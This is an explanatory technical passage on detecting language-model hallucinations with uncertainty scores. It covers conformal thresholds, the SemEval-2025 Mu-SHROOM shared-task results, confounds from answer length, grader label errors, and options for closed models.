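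When distribution shift damages the ranking, changing the threshold cannot fully repair it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers on increasingly distorted images and on tissue scans from a different hospital. As the shift grew, the accuracy of the answers the classifiers kept fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. In the standard version, the system outputs a set of candidate answers, such as two of the four options in a multiple-choice test, and the guarantee concerns how often the set contains the right one. The same idea can limit missed hallucinations. Sort the uncertainty scores of $n$ hallucinated calibration answers from lowest to highest, $V_{(1)} \le \dots \le V_{(n)}$, and flag every new answer with a score of at least

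$$t = V_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lfloor \alpha (n+1) \rfloor$$

The probability of missing a new hallucination is then at most $\alpha$. With 49 calibration hallucinations and $\alpha = 0.3$, $k$ is 15. The 49 scores divide the scale into 50 intervals, and a new hallucination's score is equally likely to fall into any of them. Fifteen intervals lie below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 15/50, or 30%.

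The argument requires the calibration and test data to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Calibrating on trivia questions and testing on medical ones breaks this assumption. Changing the model can also break it, even if the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) works out which guarantees still hold when the model runs in a different configuration from the one that produced the calibration data. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), on abstention under distribution shift, cites extensions that relax the assumption. One of them, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the threshold in response to observed errors, which requires someone to keep grading answers.

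The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so with 49 hallucinations the miss rate for one particular threshold could well be 20% or 40%. It also doesn't limit false alarms. A random score satisfies it by flagging about 70% of all answers, whether or not they are hallucinated. The number of unnecessary checks therefore still depends on the quality of the uncertainty score.

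### SmurfCat at SemEval-2025

Mu-SHROOM, a shared task in the SemEval-2025 competition, gave many teams the same data and ranked their systems on how well they marked the hallucinated spans in language models' answers in 14 languages. The main measure was intersection over union (IoU), the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. If a system marks "in 1874" and the annotators mark only "1874", IoU is 4/7, or 0.57. A second measure was the correlation between the system's probability for each character and the share of annotators who marked it.

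Rykov, Olisov and colleagues, including Vazhentsev, combined an uncertainty method with a trained span detector in their shared-task entry, *SmurfCat at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025). The uncertainty method computes the probability, entropy and claim-conditioned probability of each token and its neighbours, and a small model turns these values into a probability of hallucination. The span detector, a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on about 84,000 mostly synthetic examples, receives Wikipedia summaries related to the question and tags the parts of the answer it classifies as false. The team ran the detector with several decoding paths and set each span's probability to the share of paths that tagged it.

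The final probability is a weighted average of the two:

$$p_{\text{final}} = \alpha\, p_{\text{detector}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The team chose $\alpha$ and the threshold separately for each language. The table shows the average test results on a scale up to 100.

| System | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty part alone | 45.69 | 43.67 |
| GPT-4o with retrieved text and three examples | 49.07 | 46.77 |
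| Span detector alone | 56.56 | 57.49 |
| Combination, tuned for IoU | 58.05 | 52.88 |
| Combination, tuned for both measures | 57.66 | 58.31 |

The combination placed third in Arabic, Catalan, Finnish and Italian and in the top ten in the other languages. On its own, the uncertainty part scored only 3.4 points of IoU below GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had access to retrieved text. But adding it to the span detector helped little. With tuning for IoU, IoU rose by 1.5 points and correlation fell by 4.6 points, while with tuning for both measures, each rose by about one point.

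Even that gain depended on separate settings for each language. The best thresholds ranged from 0.24 for Chinese to 0.59 for Farsi, and the combination did worse than the span detector alone when all languages shared the same settings. Four languages, including Farsi, had no validation data. The paper lists individual settings for these languages but does not explain how the team chose those settings, so the results for these languages may be too favourable.

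Removing punctuation and spaces from the edges of the predicted spans raised the English IoU by 2.2 points, which would have moved the entry from ninth place to sixth.

The 2026 task was to mark hallucinated spans in texts about images. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li et al., 2026) reports that the best systems reached an average IoU of 0.51 across four languages. The leading English entry could plausibly have finished anywhere from first to tenth with a different sample of test items. Depending on the language, systems marked nothing in 31% to 46% of the texts, while annotators found no hallucination in only 16% to 26%. Many thresholds were therefore probably too strict, or the systems had no signal for some of the errors. Scoring by IoU encourages this caution, because a system gets full credit for a text without annotated errors only if it marks nothing.

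### Confident errors and harmless variation

A threshold can't catch a hallucination that scores lower than most sound answers. Whether this happens depends partly on where in the model's computation the score is measured. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four places: the updates that attention heads and other components make to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities, and the distribution over meanings. Each can be computed from the one before, though the last also requires some outside judgement of which texts mean the same, so information can be lost at each step.

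Different uncertainty scores can give conflicting results, as they did for two questions put to a very small version of Qwen2.5. The sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on the same wrong result, so a score based on meanings was low, but the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. For a question about an opinion, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, but all the answers took the same position. A score based on token probabilities would raise a false alarm here, while one based on meanings would not.

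The earliest signals are not always the best choice for a detector, because extracting the relevant information from them usually takes labelled examples. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* answers the question with "Mostly Not" in the rest of its title. An error that a model has learned as fact may also show no uncertainty at any of the four places.

Agnimo and colleagues tested the link between uncertainty and hallucination, and some of their results suggest that uncertainty scores can reflect response length rather than hallucination. In RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries in which people marked the unsupported passages, longer responses contained more hallucinations. For Llama 2 13B, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Counting tokens gave a ROC-AUC of 0.75, better than any of the uncertainty scores.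 Among responses of similar length, the token count was little better than chance, with ROC-AUCs of 0.54 to 0.57.

After this correction for length, MSP and claim-conditioned probability still worked for Mistral 7B, with ROC-AUCs between 0.64 and 0.75, but they were near or below chance for both Llama models. An operator can test for this problem by comparing any uncertainty score with answer length.

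Density-based scores did worst. MD and relative MD were each among the bottom five scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and RDE in 7. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated response need not be unusual, since the same model produced it in the same way as its other responses. These results weaken the case for using MD as the epistemic half of a hybrid when the inputs are familiar, but they don't show whether SATRMD, which learns from graded answers, is useful.

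Operators can use different uncertainty scores for different tasks, but they need labelled examples from each task to choose the score as well as the threshold. In the study, the ranking of the scores on one task revealed little about their ranking on another, with an average Kendall correlation of only about 0.1 for the same model. The study still concludes that uncertainty is informative under some conditions, and it names MSP and claim-conditioned probability as good candidates to test when token probabilities are available. Bakman and colleagues found that simply averaging several scores improved results noticeably, and that even a very small labelled set was enough to combine them.

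### Errors in the labels

Both tests and thresholds depend on labels, and automatic graders make mistakes. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference, and researchers often count any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination. If the reference is "1881", a correct answer of $n$ words gets a ROUGE-L of $2/(n+1)$. "She died in 1881" scores 0.40 and passes, while "She died in the year 1881" scores 0.29 and counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "She died in 1881", the false answer "She died in 1874" scores 0.75 and passes.

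*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini with human judgement on 200 answers by Mistral 7B. People agreed with only 40% of the hallucinations that ROUGE-L flagged and 74% of those that GPT-4o mini flagged. The study deliberately included many answers on which the two graders disagreed, so the error rates on ordinary answers are probably lower.

Such errors can favour detectors whose scores rise with answer length, because wordy answers also tend to have a low ROUGE-L. The table shows how ROC-AUC changed when GPT-4o mini replaced ROUGE-L as the grader.

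| Model and questions | Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o mini labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, NQ-Open | Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Llama, average of three sets | Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama, average of three sets | Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The paper reports the drop in the first row as 45.9% because it divides by the lower value. Relative to the original ROC-AUC, the drop is 31%. The results for Llama hardly changed, so poor labels do not always inflate a detector's measured performance.

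AlignScore avoids the simplest of these mistakes, but *The Illusion of Progress* warns that such learned measures can still diverge from human judgements of truth. A language model judge is usually better but still imperfect. When Agnimo and colleagues changed the judge for long answers, the new judge labelled fewer of them as hallucinated, although the comparison between uncertainty scores barely changed. A threshold might still have moved, because different answers were labelled as hallucinated.

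Label errors can damage a threshold more than a ranking. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 100 hallucinations, the grader might find every hallucination but also label 10% of the 900 sound answers as hallucinated. The calibration set would then have 190 answers labelled as hallucinations, 90 of them sound. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score, a threshold that catches 70% of the 190 has to flag about 45% of all sound answers instead of 15%. Manually checking a sample of the answers labelled as hallucinations would reveal the problem.

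A benchmark can mislead even if every label is correct. *PARALLAX* (2026) compares detectors that use a model's internal signals with a simple classifier that uses only the text. The text-only classifier outperformed the detector DRIFT on two benchmarks, HaluEval and MedHallu. The false answers in these benchmarks may differ in style from the true ones, so a detector could score well without measuring the model's uncertainty.

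Some comparisons also include too few correct or too few incorrect answers. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), a simple measure of word overlap between samples had a ROC-AUC of 0.84 for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, compared with 0.69 for semantic entropy. But the model answered only 12 of the 200 questions correctly, so the difference could be due to chance. At that error rate, flagging every answer as a hallucination would have a precision of 94%.

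### Models that hide their probabilities

HUQ-SATRMD, TAD, RAUQ and uncertainty heads need internal signals, so they can't be used with closed models. Many closed models also hide the token probabilities that MSP needs, which leaves agreement among sampled answers as the main alternative. Agnimo and colleagues found that scores based on contradictions between samples were useful for short factual answers and long descriptions, but less useful for detecting text that a supplied document doesn't support or for questions about things that don't exist. In the endoscopy benchmark, semantic entropy and a related sampling method had average ROC-AUCs of 0.48 and 0.49, no better than chance. Semantic entropy was also near chance in most of Pawar and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.4.

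Another option is to feed the finished text through an open model and use that model's token probabilities. Two teams in SHROOM-Visions did something similar with open versions of Qwen and InternVL. The probabilities measure how likely the text is under the open model, which can help if that model and the generator make different mistakes. If both learned the same falsehood, neither will give it a low probability.

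Operators of closed models should also regularly regrade a sample of answers, because a provider can change the model behind an API without changing its name. A threshold set on the earlier model's answers may then catch far fewer hallucinations than intended.
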